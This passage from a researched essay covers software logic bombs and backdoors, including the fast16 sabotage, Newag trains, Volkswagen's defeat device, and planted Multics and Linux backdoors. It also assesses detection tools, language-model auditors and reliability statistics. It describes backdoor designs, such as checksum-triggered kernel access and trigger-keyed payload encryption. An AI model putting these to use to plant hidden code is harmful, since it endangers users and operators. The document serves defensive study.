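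It is unclear what the victims saw. In Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright argues that the target was Iran and that values 1 to 5 per cent too low would probably not have seemed unusual to engineers, who would have thought their design was failing. Symantec is more cautious. In its test, the altered simulation showed the material compressing more than it should have, and an expert might have noticed that the results did not fit together.

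There is a hint in the code that somebody did notice the strange results. The code contains separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have gone back to the older version because of strange results. If so, the engineers saw a symptom and blamed the simulation software, and the attackers then added support for the version they had gone back to. However, this is an inference from the order of some rules, and Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal.

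The name fast16 became public in 2017, in a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency. One leaked file listed it with the comment "Nothing to see here – carry on". That October, someone uploaded a copy of the program to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it there in 2019, but he and a colleague worked out what it did only years later, with help from AI. Even in 2026, only one antivirus program flagged the main file, and with limited confidence.

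fast16 dates from 2005, and the first public account of it came 21 years later. It cannot have been dangerous that whole time, because its driver does not run on Windows 7 or later. Researchers found it by searching old files for an unusual programming language and then reading the code. As far as is known, no victim's complaint contributed to the discovery.

### Newag's trains

In Poland, a train was allegedly programmed to stop running after a visit to an independent workshop. The manufacturer, Newag, had sold its Impuls trains to several regional operators, including Lower Silesian Railways. In 2022 Lower Silesian Railways hired an independent firm, SPS, instead of Newag for a major overhaul. SPS followed the manual and put the trains back together, but they would not move, even though the on-board computer reported that everything was in order.

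SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who copied and analyzed the software from the trains' control computers. They reported several conditions that could lock a train, including standing still for a long time, as a train does during an overhaul. One version of the software used the satellite coordinates of particular workshops, including those of Newag's competitors, and locked the train if it spent at least ten days at one of them. The researchers also found a way to unlock the trains, which had been idle for months.

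In one train, Dragon Sector also found code that reported a compressor fault if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer may have meant "from 21 November 2021 onwards", but the condition is true only in the last part of November and the last part of December. The fault would therefore disappear on 1 December, return on the 21st and disappear again at New Year. A mechanic who saw it come and go would have had good reason to suspect the compressor. Shamoon's date check had the same mistake.

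Ordinary service could not meet the workshop condition, because a train carrying passengers does not stand for ten days at a competitor's workshop. Like Davis Lu's kill switch, the code depended on an event outside normal operation, in this case the loss of a maintenance contract rather than a disabled account.

Newag denies putting any such conditions in its software. It has called the accusations a smear that benefits a competitor and suggested that someone else may have altered the code. It sued Dragon Sector's researchers and SPS for copyright infringement and unfair competition. Polish prosecutors opened their own investigation.

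SPS had a commercial interest in the result and was paying the researchers. But the coordinates of several competing workshops are hard to explain as an accident, and Dragon Sector has presented its analysis in enough detail for other specialists to criticise. The evidence that the conditions exist seems stronger than the evidence about who wrote them, because extracting code from a train shows what is in the computer on that day but not how it got there.

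### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's emissions software kept pollution low during official tests and let the cars pollute on ordinary roads, the reverse of a payload that stays harmless until a special condition occurs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in its September 2015 notice of violation that the software detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. In a test laboratory, for example, the wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers.

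The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the software reduced their effect, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had this kind of software.

Owners noticed nothing wrong, because drivers could not see nitrogen oxides at these levels and the cars were economical and pleasant to drive. Regulators had years of passed tests. Another hundred tests in the same laboratory would have produced the same result, because each one recreated the condition under which the cars were clean.

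A team at West Virginia University made the discovery while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment measuring the emissions. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit, which made it less plausible that road driving or the equipment had caused the high readings. Both Volkswagens had passed when the researchers tested them in a laboratory.

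The measurements alone did not show intent, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In December 2014 it began a recall to update the software. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. As with XZ, a plausible technical explanation gave the people responsible more time, in this case more than a year rather than a few weeks.

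### Symptoms that came before the main effect

Not all the periods in the table were dormant. The SolarWinds attackers were using their backdoor at some customers while it was idle at others, and Volkswagen's cars were polluting from the start.

| Case | What users saw | How long it went on | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIH | Working computers until 26 April | Months before the first payload | Antivirus detection in 1998 |
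| South Korea, 2013 | Working computers until about 2 p.m. | Possibly under an hour | Activation |
| Shamoon | Working computers until the wiping date | Probably hours | Activation |
| SolarWinds | Orion working normally | About eight and a half months | An alert about an intruder's phone, then reading the code |
| XZ Utils | Memory errors and slightly slower logins | 33 days after release | Side effect, then reading the code |
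| NuGet packages | Mostly working software | One to two years or more | Reading the code |
| fast16 | Wrong results in a narrow class of simulations | 21 years until the first public account | Reading the code |
| Newag (denied by the company) | Trains that would not start after an overhaul | Not established | Activation, then reading the code |
| Volkswagen | Good cars and passed tests | Model years 2009 to 2015 | Independent measurement on the road |

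XZ Utils is the one clear case in which a malfunction exposed the code before anyone is known to have used it. In two other cases, side effects appeared too late to prevent the first harm. At FireEye, the alert came after the break-in. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had been at work for three years when it spread to computers elsewhere and made them crash, according to Zetter's *Zero Day*.

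Whether dormant code produces a symptom depends largely on how much it has to do before its trigger. The XZ backdoor had to find and replace part of another program each time that program started, which took measurable time. CIH had to alter other files to spread, which gave antivirus companies something to look for. A NuGet package that only compares today's date with one in 2027 adds far less than a millionth of a second to a database query, a delay that even someone running fine performance tests, as Freund was, would not have noticed.

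## Experiments with planted code and tools for finding it

Socket found the NuGet packages by reading code that was causing no problems. This does not show how many similar packages analysts have read and wrongly judged clean. Experiments with planted code can measure how often analysts miss it.

### Two backdoors in Multics

MIT and its partners began designing the Multics operating system in the mid-1960s so that many people could share one large computer without being able to read each other's files. In the early 1970s, the Air Force proposed a project to make Multics more secure for use at the Pentagon. Honeywell, which by then sold Multics, at first declined because it thought the system was secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, attacked Multics to show that it was not. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) covers their work from March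 1972 to June 1973.

In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, the Multics developer Van Vleck writes that the Air Force team got in through an obsolete entry point left over from a student's thesis. The entry point did nothing useful but handled its inputs incorrectly, and the team used this flaw to make the core of the system alter itself. They then installed a tool that could read any file and change any location in memory. At a meeting, they handed Van Vleck his password on a slip of paper.

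*Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) describes two backdoors planted partly to test whether Honeywell's quality checks would catch them and whether Honeywell would send them to customers. The first was on an older computer model, the 645, and needed a password so that nobody would set it off by accident or during testing. It never reached customers because Honeywell was phasing that model out.

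Karger and Schell put the second backdoor into the development system for the newer 6180, in a routine that controls access rights. They made it harmless, though changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon, where the two confirmed that it had arrived.

The 1974 report contained a brief hint about this backdoor, but nobody found the code until about a year after publication. It returned an odd error during an intensive security audit at General Motors, which also used Multics. By then it had been in the system for at least a year, or about two if the officers planted it before their study ended. As with XZ, people who were already looking closely found the code through a side effect.

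Van Vleck disagrees, writing that nobody ever discovered a backdoor in any 6180 Multics. Karger and Schell are probably right, since they planted the code and can name the routine, the customer and the audit. They also mention a description of the discovery on the Multics website, where Van Vleck's article appears. He may have meant that nobody found a backdoor planted by a real enemy.

Schell wrote in *Computer Security* (1979) that the backdoor took up fewer than 10 of 100,000 instructions, and that the manufacturer, Honeywell, could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. But the backdoor he described both needed a password and went out to every customer, which seems to combine two backdoors that the 2002 account keeps apart, so it is unclear which one Honeywell failed to find or how hard it searched. The year that passed after the published hint is better evidence,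 although the hint was brief and Honeywell may have overlooked it.

Other records would not have helped much. The officers rehearsed their attack on the Air Force's own Multics system before using it on MIT's, so they made few mistakes at MIT. They then altered the dates that showed when files had last changed, so an administrator who checked those dates would have found nothing unusual.

The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code so that the Air Force could rebuild the system itself. Rebuilding from clean source would have removed both backdoors, because the officers had patched only the finished program. Their report described how an attacker could get around this by altering the compiler, the program that turns source code into a finished program, so that it added the backdoor whenever it built Multics. The altered compiler could also detect when it was building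 a new compiler and pass the alteration on. Ken Thompson later built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and described it in a 1984 lecture.

Karger and Schell also point to Easter eggs, the jokes that programmers hide in commercial products. Most appear only after an unusual key or password, and managers usually have not authorised them. They are harmless, but each one that reaches customers has passed quality checks meant to cover the whole product.

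Schell thought the military was making the mistake Germany had made with its Enigma cipher. The Germans were puzzled that the Allies knew where German submarines were, but did not accept that anyone had broken the cipher. Schell wrote that people were already citing the lack of intelligence about break-ins as evidence that the Air Force's computers were secure, and argued that "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security". He was not neutral, since he was also arguing in the article that the Air Force needed the computer-security work it had stopped in 1976. But the backdoor at the Pentagon supports his view, because the machine ran for months with planted code its operators did not know about.

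### Eleven statements in Linux

Schell later co-advised the second demonstration, a master's thesis by US Navy officer Emory Anderson, so it is not entirely independent of the first. In *A Demonstration of the Subversion Threat*, Anderson (2002) added a backdoor to the kernel, or core, of Linux. The backdoor took eleven statements in C, in a system with millions of lines, and gave an outsider access to every file on a server.

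The backdoor had two parts, in unrelated areas of the kernel. The first was in the code that receives network messages. Each message carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiving computer detect damage in transit. When the checksum is incorrect, Linux normally logs an error and discards the message. Before Linux did this, Anderson's code checked whether the incorrect checksum was 213 or 2113. If so, the code switched the backdoor on and took a user number from another field in the same message.

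The second part was in the function that decides whether a user may open a file. While the backdoor was on, this function approved every request from the chosen user number, even if no account had that number, and treated everyone else normally. A second message, with a wrong checksum of 312 or 3112, switched the backdoor off.

An administrator would have seen no extra program running, and ordinary users would have had the access they were supposed to have. Nobody could have detected the backdoor from years of correct decisions about those users' files, because the added code changed the decision for only one user number, and only while the backdoor was on.

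Anderson's trigger was short enough to go off by accident. This kind of checksum has 16 bits, so it has 65,536 possible values, and two of them switched the backdoor on. A message damaged at random would have had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of doing so. A busy server might eventually have received such a message, but probably nobody would have noticed, because the user number in it usually wouldn't have matched any account.

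He could easily have used a longer trigger. If it had 128 bits, a tester making a billion guesses a second would need about 10²² years to try every possibility. She would also have to know which part of the system to send her guesses to and what change to look for after each one. Anderson concludes that testing cannot show whether a system contains a well-designed backdoor. He is right about black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

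He makes the same claim about reading source code, but his demonstration did not test it. He made no serious attempt to disguise the planted code and did not ask anyone to look for it. The code added two variables, one called "activated", to a function that controls file access. A reviewer who opened that function would have had a good chance of noticing the code, and a comparison with the official version would have shown all eleven of its statements.

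A professional would have hidden the backdoor more carefully. Anderson suggests altering a piece of low-level code that many parts of Linux use to look up the current user, so that the change would seem to have little to do with file access. He adds that programmers often leave code alone when they do not understand it and it causes no problems. An attacker could also change the compiler or the finished program, and the backdoor would then never appear in the source code.

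These are good reasons to think that a reviewer might miss a backdoor, but they do not support Anderson's occasional claim that reviewers always will. He is more convincing when he distinguishes finding a particular backdoor from being sure that a system contains none. His own eleven statements would be fairly easy to find, but finding them would not prove that the system had no other backdoor.

Anderson argued that an attacker with access to a company's development work would find its closed-source product no harder to alter than an open-source one. In 2003 Jessica Murray, at the same school, demonstrated an attack on a version of Windows. *A framework for dynamic subversion*, another thesis from the school, argues that anyone with access to an operating system's code could add a fairly elaborate backdoor with modest effort.

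### How much human reviewers find

Measuring a detection rate requires several people to search the same code without knowing what is in it. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*). On average, a reviewer found 2.33 of the flaws, or one in three, and nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report flaws.

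If each reviewer independently had a one-in-three chance of finding each flaw, two reviewers would together find 56 per cent of the flaws on average (1 − (2/3)²), and five would find 87 per cent. The real gain from adding reviewers would probably be smaller, because reviewers often overlook the same flaws.

The result applies only loosely to logic bombs. The flaws were well-known kinds of security mistake, such as failing to check what a user types, which reviewers can learn to recognise, but a saboteur can make his code look like a routine part of the program. Some real logic bombs would still have been easier to spot than these flaws, including Makwana's once an engineer had scrolled down to it. The reviewers also had a small application to read, whereas most people reviewing an operating system would read only a tiny part of it.

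### Searching for triggers automatically

Most tools for finding logic bombs look for a check on something like the date, a phone's location or an incoming message, then work out which instructions run only if the check succeeds. If one of those instructions does something sensitive, such as deleting files or sending data away, the tool reports it.

*Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2008) describes MineSweeper, a tool that uses a related method. It runs a program while treating inputs such as the date as unknowns, like x in an equation. When the program reaches a condition that depends on an unknown, MineSweeper calculates a value that would make the condition true. Analysts can then run the program with that value and watch what it does. The tester who moved the clock on Omega's server had to guess which dates to test, whereas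 MineSweeper would try to work them out from the code.

The researchers tested MineSweeper on four real malicious programs and found the hidden behaviour in all four. But an analyst has to specify which kinds of input might be triggers, and the researchers already knew that the programs were malicious. The test showed that the method can work, but it did not measure how many false alarms the tool would raise among ordinary programs.

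*TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that searches Android apps for suspiciously narrow checks on time, location or text messages that control a sensitive action. The tool detected every sample in a small set of malicious apps. Among 9,582 apps from Google's store, its false-alarm rate was 0.38 per cent, or about 36 apps. It also led the researchers to two previously unreported backdoors.

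The tool cut the number of apps someone would have to examine from nearly ten thousand to a few dozen, which is a good result. But if the two backdoors were the only real logic bombs among the apps it flagged, about one alarm in 19 was correct.

Samhi and Bartel, whose study also described the SMS-bomb, wrote their own version of TriggerScope and ran it on more than 500,000 apps. It was fast enough to analyse that many, but they could reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.3 per cent only through measures such as removing 90 per cent of the actions that the tool treated as sensitive. A logic bomb whose payload used one of the removed actions would have gone unreported. They concluded that the method could help an analyst locate malicious code faster, but could not realistically detect every logic bomb automatically in a large collection.

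The two teams' figures conflict less than they appear to, because the number of alarms depends heavily on which sensitive actions the researchers put on the list, and many of those actions are normal in some apps. A short list produces few false alarms but misses more payloads. Readers can learn little about a tool from a low false-alarm rate unless its developers also report what they set it to ignore.

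Difuzer, from Samhi and colleagues, first finds hidden sensitive operations, then uses a statistical model to pick out those with unusual triggers. In the researchers' evaluation, 99.02 per cent of its reports were suspicious hidden operations of the kind it was designed to find, but only 29.7 per cent of those were logic bombs, or about 29 in every 100 reports.

Difuzer's 99.02 per cent and TriggerScope's 0.38 per cent are not comparable, because the first is the share of alarms that were correct and the second is the share of harmless apps that set off an alarm. The two tools also had different targets. For finding logic bombs, the most useful figure for Difuzer is the 29 in 100. That rate is workable for an analyst, who can read 100 short pieces of code and decide which are malicious, but poor for a system that deletes apps automatically.

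### Language models as searchers

Language models can read code without a fixed list of triggers, and can also consider what a program is supposed to do. In early 2026 the software company Quesma, working with a member of Dragon Sector, tested this with a benchmark called BinaryAudit. They added backdoors to open-source programs, then gave several models the compiled programs without the source code, along with the tools human analysts use to reverse-engineer them.

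The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 per cent of the backdoors. Quesma described the backdoors as relatively obvious, so a skilled attacker's code would presumably have been harder to find. Most of the models also had high false-alarm rates on programs that contained no backdoor. These figures are for models from early 2026, and later models may do better.

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a company uses a model to search 10,000 programs, 10 of which contain a backdoor. The model finds half of the backdoors but also flags 20 per cent of the clean programs. It would produce 5 correct reports and 1,998 false ones, so a reviewer would have to check about 400 reports for each real backdoor. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the model would produce about 10 false reports and be very useful, even though it still missed half of the backdoors.

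A model can describe the code it thinks is malicious, and a person can often check a specific description faster than they could read the whole program. A report that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In Quesma's test, the best model missed half of some fairly obvious backdoors, so a report of no backdoor would only have roughly halved the chance that one was there. The model would have been even more likely to miss a well-disguised one.

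### What theory rules out

No detection tool can be right about every program. Fred Cohen proved this for computer viruses in the 1980s, and his argument also works for logic bombs. Suppose a detector always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code and erases the user's files only if the detector reports that the program is harmless. That report would be wrong, and so would a report that the program is harmful, because the program would then do nothing.

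Henry Rice had proved more generally in 1953 that no single method can always correctly answer a question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for every program.

These results rule out a method that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program, but they do not make searching for malicious code hopeless. A tool can avoid the problem by sometimes returning "unknown", or by flagging every program it cannot show to be safe. It can also be right about most of the programs that people actually write. Marsh's payroll code, for example, checks for one name and erases one file, and an analyst can see that by reading those lines.

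A saboteur can make the code much harder to read by encrypting the payload with the trigger value as the key and storing only a hash of that value in the program. Without the key, nobody can read the payload or the trigger.

### What reading the code adds, and what it costs

Anderson uses an example from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to show how much can depend on seeing inside a system. A sealed box adds two 72-bit numbers. There are 2¹⁴⁴ possible pairs, or about 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to test. A dishonest designer could make the box give a wrong answer for one secret pair, and a lifetime of correct sums would not reveal it.

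Now suppose that an engineer can open the box and finds 72 one-bit adders in a row, each passing a carry to the next. Each adder has three inputs, so there are only eight input combinations to test. The engineer can test every adder completely in 72 × 8 = 576 trials, then check that the adders are connected properly and that the box contains nothing else. This gives her good evidence about sums nobody has tried, which no record of past sums could provide.

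This only works if the system is built in parts small enough to check. In the 1970s the Air Force, Honeywell and others began redesigning Multics around a small, verifiable core, but the Air Force ordered the work stopped in August 1976. Karger and Schell recall that the project was going well and was inexpensive by military standards. Anderson says that manufacturers had built systems with this kind of protection by the mid-1980s, but that few people used them because buyers preferred more features.

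Software has mostly grown larger. The core of Multics was about 628 kilobytes in 1973, when people considered it very large. By Karger and Schell's rough figures, a single security module for Linux, with its example policy, was about 1,767 kilobytes in 2002, not counting Linux itself.

For most existing software, inspection means reading part of the code, with tools to suggest where to look. It can find a logic bomb on the day someone plants it, years before the trigger, whereas watching the program run can do so only if the planted code has a side effect. But reviewers miss things, every alarm takes time to check, and the result applies only to the version they read. When a programmer changes the system, someone has to read at least the changes, while the operating history keeps growing without extra work.

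## What failure-free operation can and cannot prove

How much a failure-free record proves depends on what could have gone wrong during the period it covers. For ordinary faults, a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every day, and a failure on one day does not affect the chance of a failure on another. Its chance of getting through one day without failing is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record is. Statisticians often use 5 per cent as the cutoff, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

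After 500 clean days, the 95 per cent upper bound on the daily failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing that record. For 99 per cent confidence, the numerator rises to 4.6 and the bound to 0.92 per cent.

A bound of 0.6 per cent per day is weak, because a system that failed at that rate would break down every 167 days on average, or about twice a year. The true rate may be much lower, but 500 days without a failure are too few to show it.

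In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which uses the operating record to update an observer's earlier belief about the failure rate. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ days without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for t more. After 500 clean days, the next 30 have a 94 per cent chance of being clean, but the next 500 have only a 50 per cent chance. On this reasoning, a clean record supports high confidence only for a period much shorter than the record.

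### Targets that testing cannot reach

A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about one in ten. But an observer with no prior opinion would have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds that the next billion would also be failure-free. One machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

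An observer with stronger prior beliefs needs less testing, but then their confidence comes mostly from those beliefs. In Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, the chance of t more failure-free hours after t₀ hours without failure is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ, where a and b represent the prior belief. If a is 1, b is equivalent to a number of failure-free hours that the observer assumes before the test starts. The observer would need to assume 999,000 such hours to have even odds of a million more after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours.

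Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics. At their target rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, a test of one copy would take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Most systems also need far less reliability than an airliner. For a payroll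 office, a few clean years may be enough to rule out frequent accidental faults.

### What “proven in use” rules demand

Engineers who want to reuse existing software in a safety system sometimes argue that it has already run reliably elsewhere. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows this argument and calls it "proven in use". The standard grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. For functions that run continuously, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the failure-free hours needed for 95 per cent confidence that software meets each level. SIL 1 requires 300,000 hours, or 34 years on one machine, and SIL 4 requires 300 million hours, or 34,000 years.

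Some standards recommend less operating experience. The railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours and at least two years' experience for SIL 3 and 4, according to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015). By the 3/n calculation, a million failure-free hours give an upper bound of three failures per million hours, which is 30 times too high for SIL 3. The standard also recommends a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes, which would have to make up the difference.

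Operating hours count only if they come from the same program in the same conditions and every failure was recorded. Cristal Standards (2026) lists the conditions in IEC 61508 as a stable documented history, a matching environment, no significant design changes, and investigation of failures in the field. The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding" and adds that the user needs a formal system for recording failures that separates safe ones from dangerous ones. These requirements follow from the formula, because a design change or a new environment can change p, and an unrecorded failure means that a day with a failure is counted as failure-free.

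*Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) examines the same problem. It was written for the US Federal Aviation Administration but is not official policy. Applying its questions can sharply reduce how much of a program's operating history counts as evidence. If some customers install a patch and others do not, the supplier's total combines hours from different programs. If 10,000 copies are in use but only 10 do a job like the proposed one, only those 10 count. Flight hours greatly overstate how long a function has run if it runs only during landing. Users who find a way round a fault may also stop reporting it.

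Ferrell and Ferrell point out that a longer operating period is stronger evidence only because users are more likely to have exercised all the functions the new system needs.

Three well-known accidents show how a good record can mislead when conditions change:

- The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself in June 1996 because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration produced a value that the software could not handle.
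- During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud. Its designers had expected it to run for hours at a time, but after days of continuous running its clock had drifted too far. A thousand clean runs of a few hours would have been no evidence about the fourth day.
- The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults needed a particular series of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators had to practise before they could type that fast. The early clean record was partly a record of slow typists.

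Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25 had accumulated about 50,000 failure-free hours by the day before its first accident, a sixth of what SIL 1 requires. The estimate is generous because they count each treatment as an hour.

IEC (2016) limits proven-in-use claims for existing software to SIL 1 and SIL 2. The next edition of IEC 61508, which The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects in early 2027, will revise the guidance on such claims. The requirement for an identical program also makes frequent updates harder. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that the requirement can stop developers from quickly improving a machine-learning component by retraining it.

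Engineers wrote these rules with accidental faults in mind, and the mathematics behind them does not account for time bombs. Schäbe and Braband simplify their model by leaving out software that reads the system time. Ladkin and Littlewood observe that the clock times in a log never recur, so engineers must convert them to relative times before they can compare past inputs with future ones. This conversion is sensible for most programs, but it removes the calendar date, which a time bomb depends on.

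### A time bomb with an unknown date

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has planted a time bomb in a system, with a trigger date equally likely to be any of the next 1,000 days, and that the first 500 days pass without incident. Those quiet days were certain if there is no bomb and had a probability of one half if there is one, because half of the possible dates have passed. The Bayes factor, which is how many times as likely an observation is under one hypothesis as under another, is therefore 2 in favour of no bomb.

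Imagine 100,000 such systems, of which 1,000 start with a bomb. After 500 days, 500 of the bombs have gone off and 99,500 systems still have clean records. Of these, 500 contain a bomb. A clean record therefore gives some reassurance, because it lowers the probability that a system contains a bomb from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

After 500 days without a failure, though, a system is no less likely to fail the next day than it was on the first. One of the 100,000 systems fails on the first day, and one of the remaining 99,500 fails on day 501, so the risk stays at about 1 in 100,000. The chance that a bomb is present has halved, but any remaining bomb has only 500 possible dates left, so its chance of going off the next day has doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and the two changes cancel out.

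The table compares this bomb with an accidental fault and with a bomb whose date cannot fall in the first 500 days. Each entry gives the chance that the fault or bomb is present, followed by the chance that it causes harm the next day.

| What may be hidden (1% chance at the start) | At the start | After 500 quiet days | After 999 quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental fault that strikes on 1 day in 1,000, at random | 1%; 1 in 100,000 | 0.61%; 1 in 164,000 | 0.37%; 1 in 270,000 |
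| Time bomb set for one of days 1 to 1,000 | 1%; 1 in 100,000 | 0.50%; 1 in 99,500 | 0.001%; 1 in 99,000 |
| Time bomb set for one of days 501 to 1,500 | 1%; no chance | 1%; 1 in 100,000 | 0.50%; 1 in 99,500 |

With the accidental fault, each quiet day slightly lowers the estimated risk of failure the next day. With the later time bomb, the first 500 days provide no evidence either way (a Bayes factor of 1), because the system would have been equally quiet with or without it. The daily risk then rises from zero to 1 in 100,000 without any change in the system's behaviour. A saboteur who knows that his employer tests new software for 500 days has good reason to choose a date after the trial ends. Users of the NuGet packages set to trigger in 2027 and 2028 were in the same position, since quiet days before then were not evidence against a bomb.

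The 3/n bound assumes a steady failure rate, so it does not apply to a time bomb. If the bomb is set for day 501, a clean record on the evening of day 500 still gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent on the daily chance of failure, while the real chance of failure the next day is 100 per cent.

Treating every date as equally likely is an assumption. If nine in ten saboteurs chose a date in the first 500 days, 500 days without an incident would cut the chance of a bomb from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the daily risk would also fall. Studies of known cases cannot settle which assumption is closer to the truth, because they are most likely to miss the bombs set for the most distant dates.

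Reading the code affects the risk differently from quiet operation, even when the Bayes factor is the same. Suppose a reviewer who would find half of all bombs, whatever their dates, reads the program on the first day and finds nothing. The chance that it contains a bomb falls to 0.5 per cent, just as it does after 500 quiet days. Unlike the quiet days, the review also halves the chance of activation the next day, to about 1 in 200,000, because the reviewer was as likely to find a bomb due tomorrow as one due in two years.

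### Conditions that never arose

Some triggers cannot occur while the record is being collected. Marsh's payroll code, for example, could not erase anything while his name was on the staff list. After 1,000 clean nights while he was employed, the 3/n calculation gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent a night. But if there was a 1 per cent chance at the start that he had planted such code, the clean nights did not reduce it. The chance of losing the personnel file on the night he left was still 1 per cent, more than three times the calculated bound. Davis Lu's kill switch at Eaton likewise could not trigger until the company disabled his account.

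Ladkin and Littlewood describe an innocent equivalent, the maintenance mode that some critical software enters when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The maintainers know the combination, but a customer may not, and the operating history that the maintainers supply will usually leave out maintenance because it isn't normal use. If the customer's own equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally stop doing its job, however good its history. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones, not just a very similar one. They add that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continuously.

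They also mention a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS, the satellite positioning system. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Normal operation would seldom reveal such a dependence, because the satellite signal is nearly always there, just as Marsh's name was.

### A thousand copies with one date

Suppose 1,000 copies of a program run for 30 days without failure. If the copies fail independently, this amounts to 30,000 machine-days, and the upper bound on the daily failure rate is 3/30,000, or 0.01 per cent.

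Now suppose that the program may contain the time bomb from the first example, with its date somewhere in the next 1,000 days. Either every copy has the bomb or none does, and all the bombs are set for the same day. Roger Duronio's code, for example, was set for the same minute on about 1,000 machines. Only 30 of the 1,000 possible dates have passed, so the chance that the program contains a bomb falls from 1 per cent to 0.97 per cent, as it would with a single copy. Someone who treated the 30,000 machine-days as separate chances to set off the bomb would wrongly put the odds of missing it at 0.999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 11 trillion.

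Even programs that different people write separately can fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also note that if separately written versions failed together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely not reveal the problem.

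Extra copies help if someone deliberately varies the condition. A tester with 1,000 isolated copies could set each clock to a different one of the 1,000 dates and test them all in a single day. She would learn far more this way than from 30 days on the real calendar, but she would still miss a bomb with a mistake that its author later fixes, like Yung-Hsun Lin's, or one whose author sends the date later, as the attackers could with Shamoon's second version.

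### When wide and varied use lowers the risk

Conditions on real systems vary from day to day. Thousands of people use them in odd ways, and for many triggers, one of those people will sooner or later do whatever sets off the code.

If each input independently has probability q of containing the trigger, the chance that none of n inputs contains it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 0.7 per cent for 5,000 inputs. If we initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the program contained such a bomb, 5,000 inputs without a failure would lower it to less than 0.01 per cent.

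Wide use exposes rare accidental faults in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single user would almost certainly never meet such a fault, but 10,000 users running the program continuously would, between them, meet it about twice a year.

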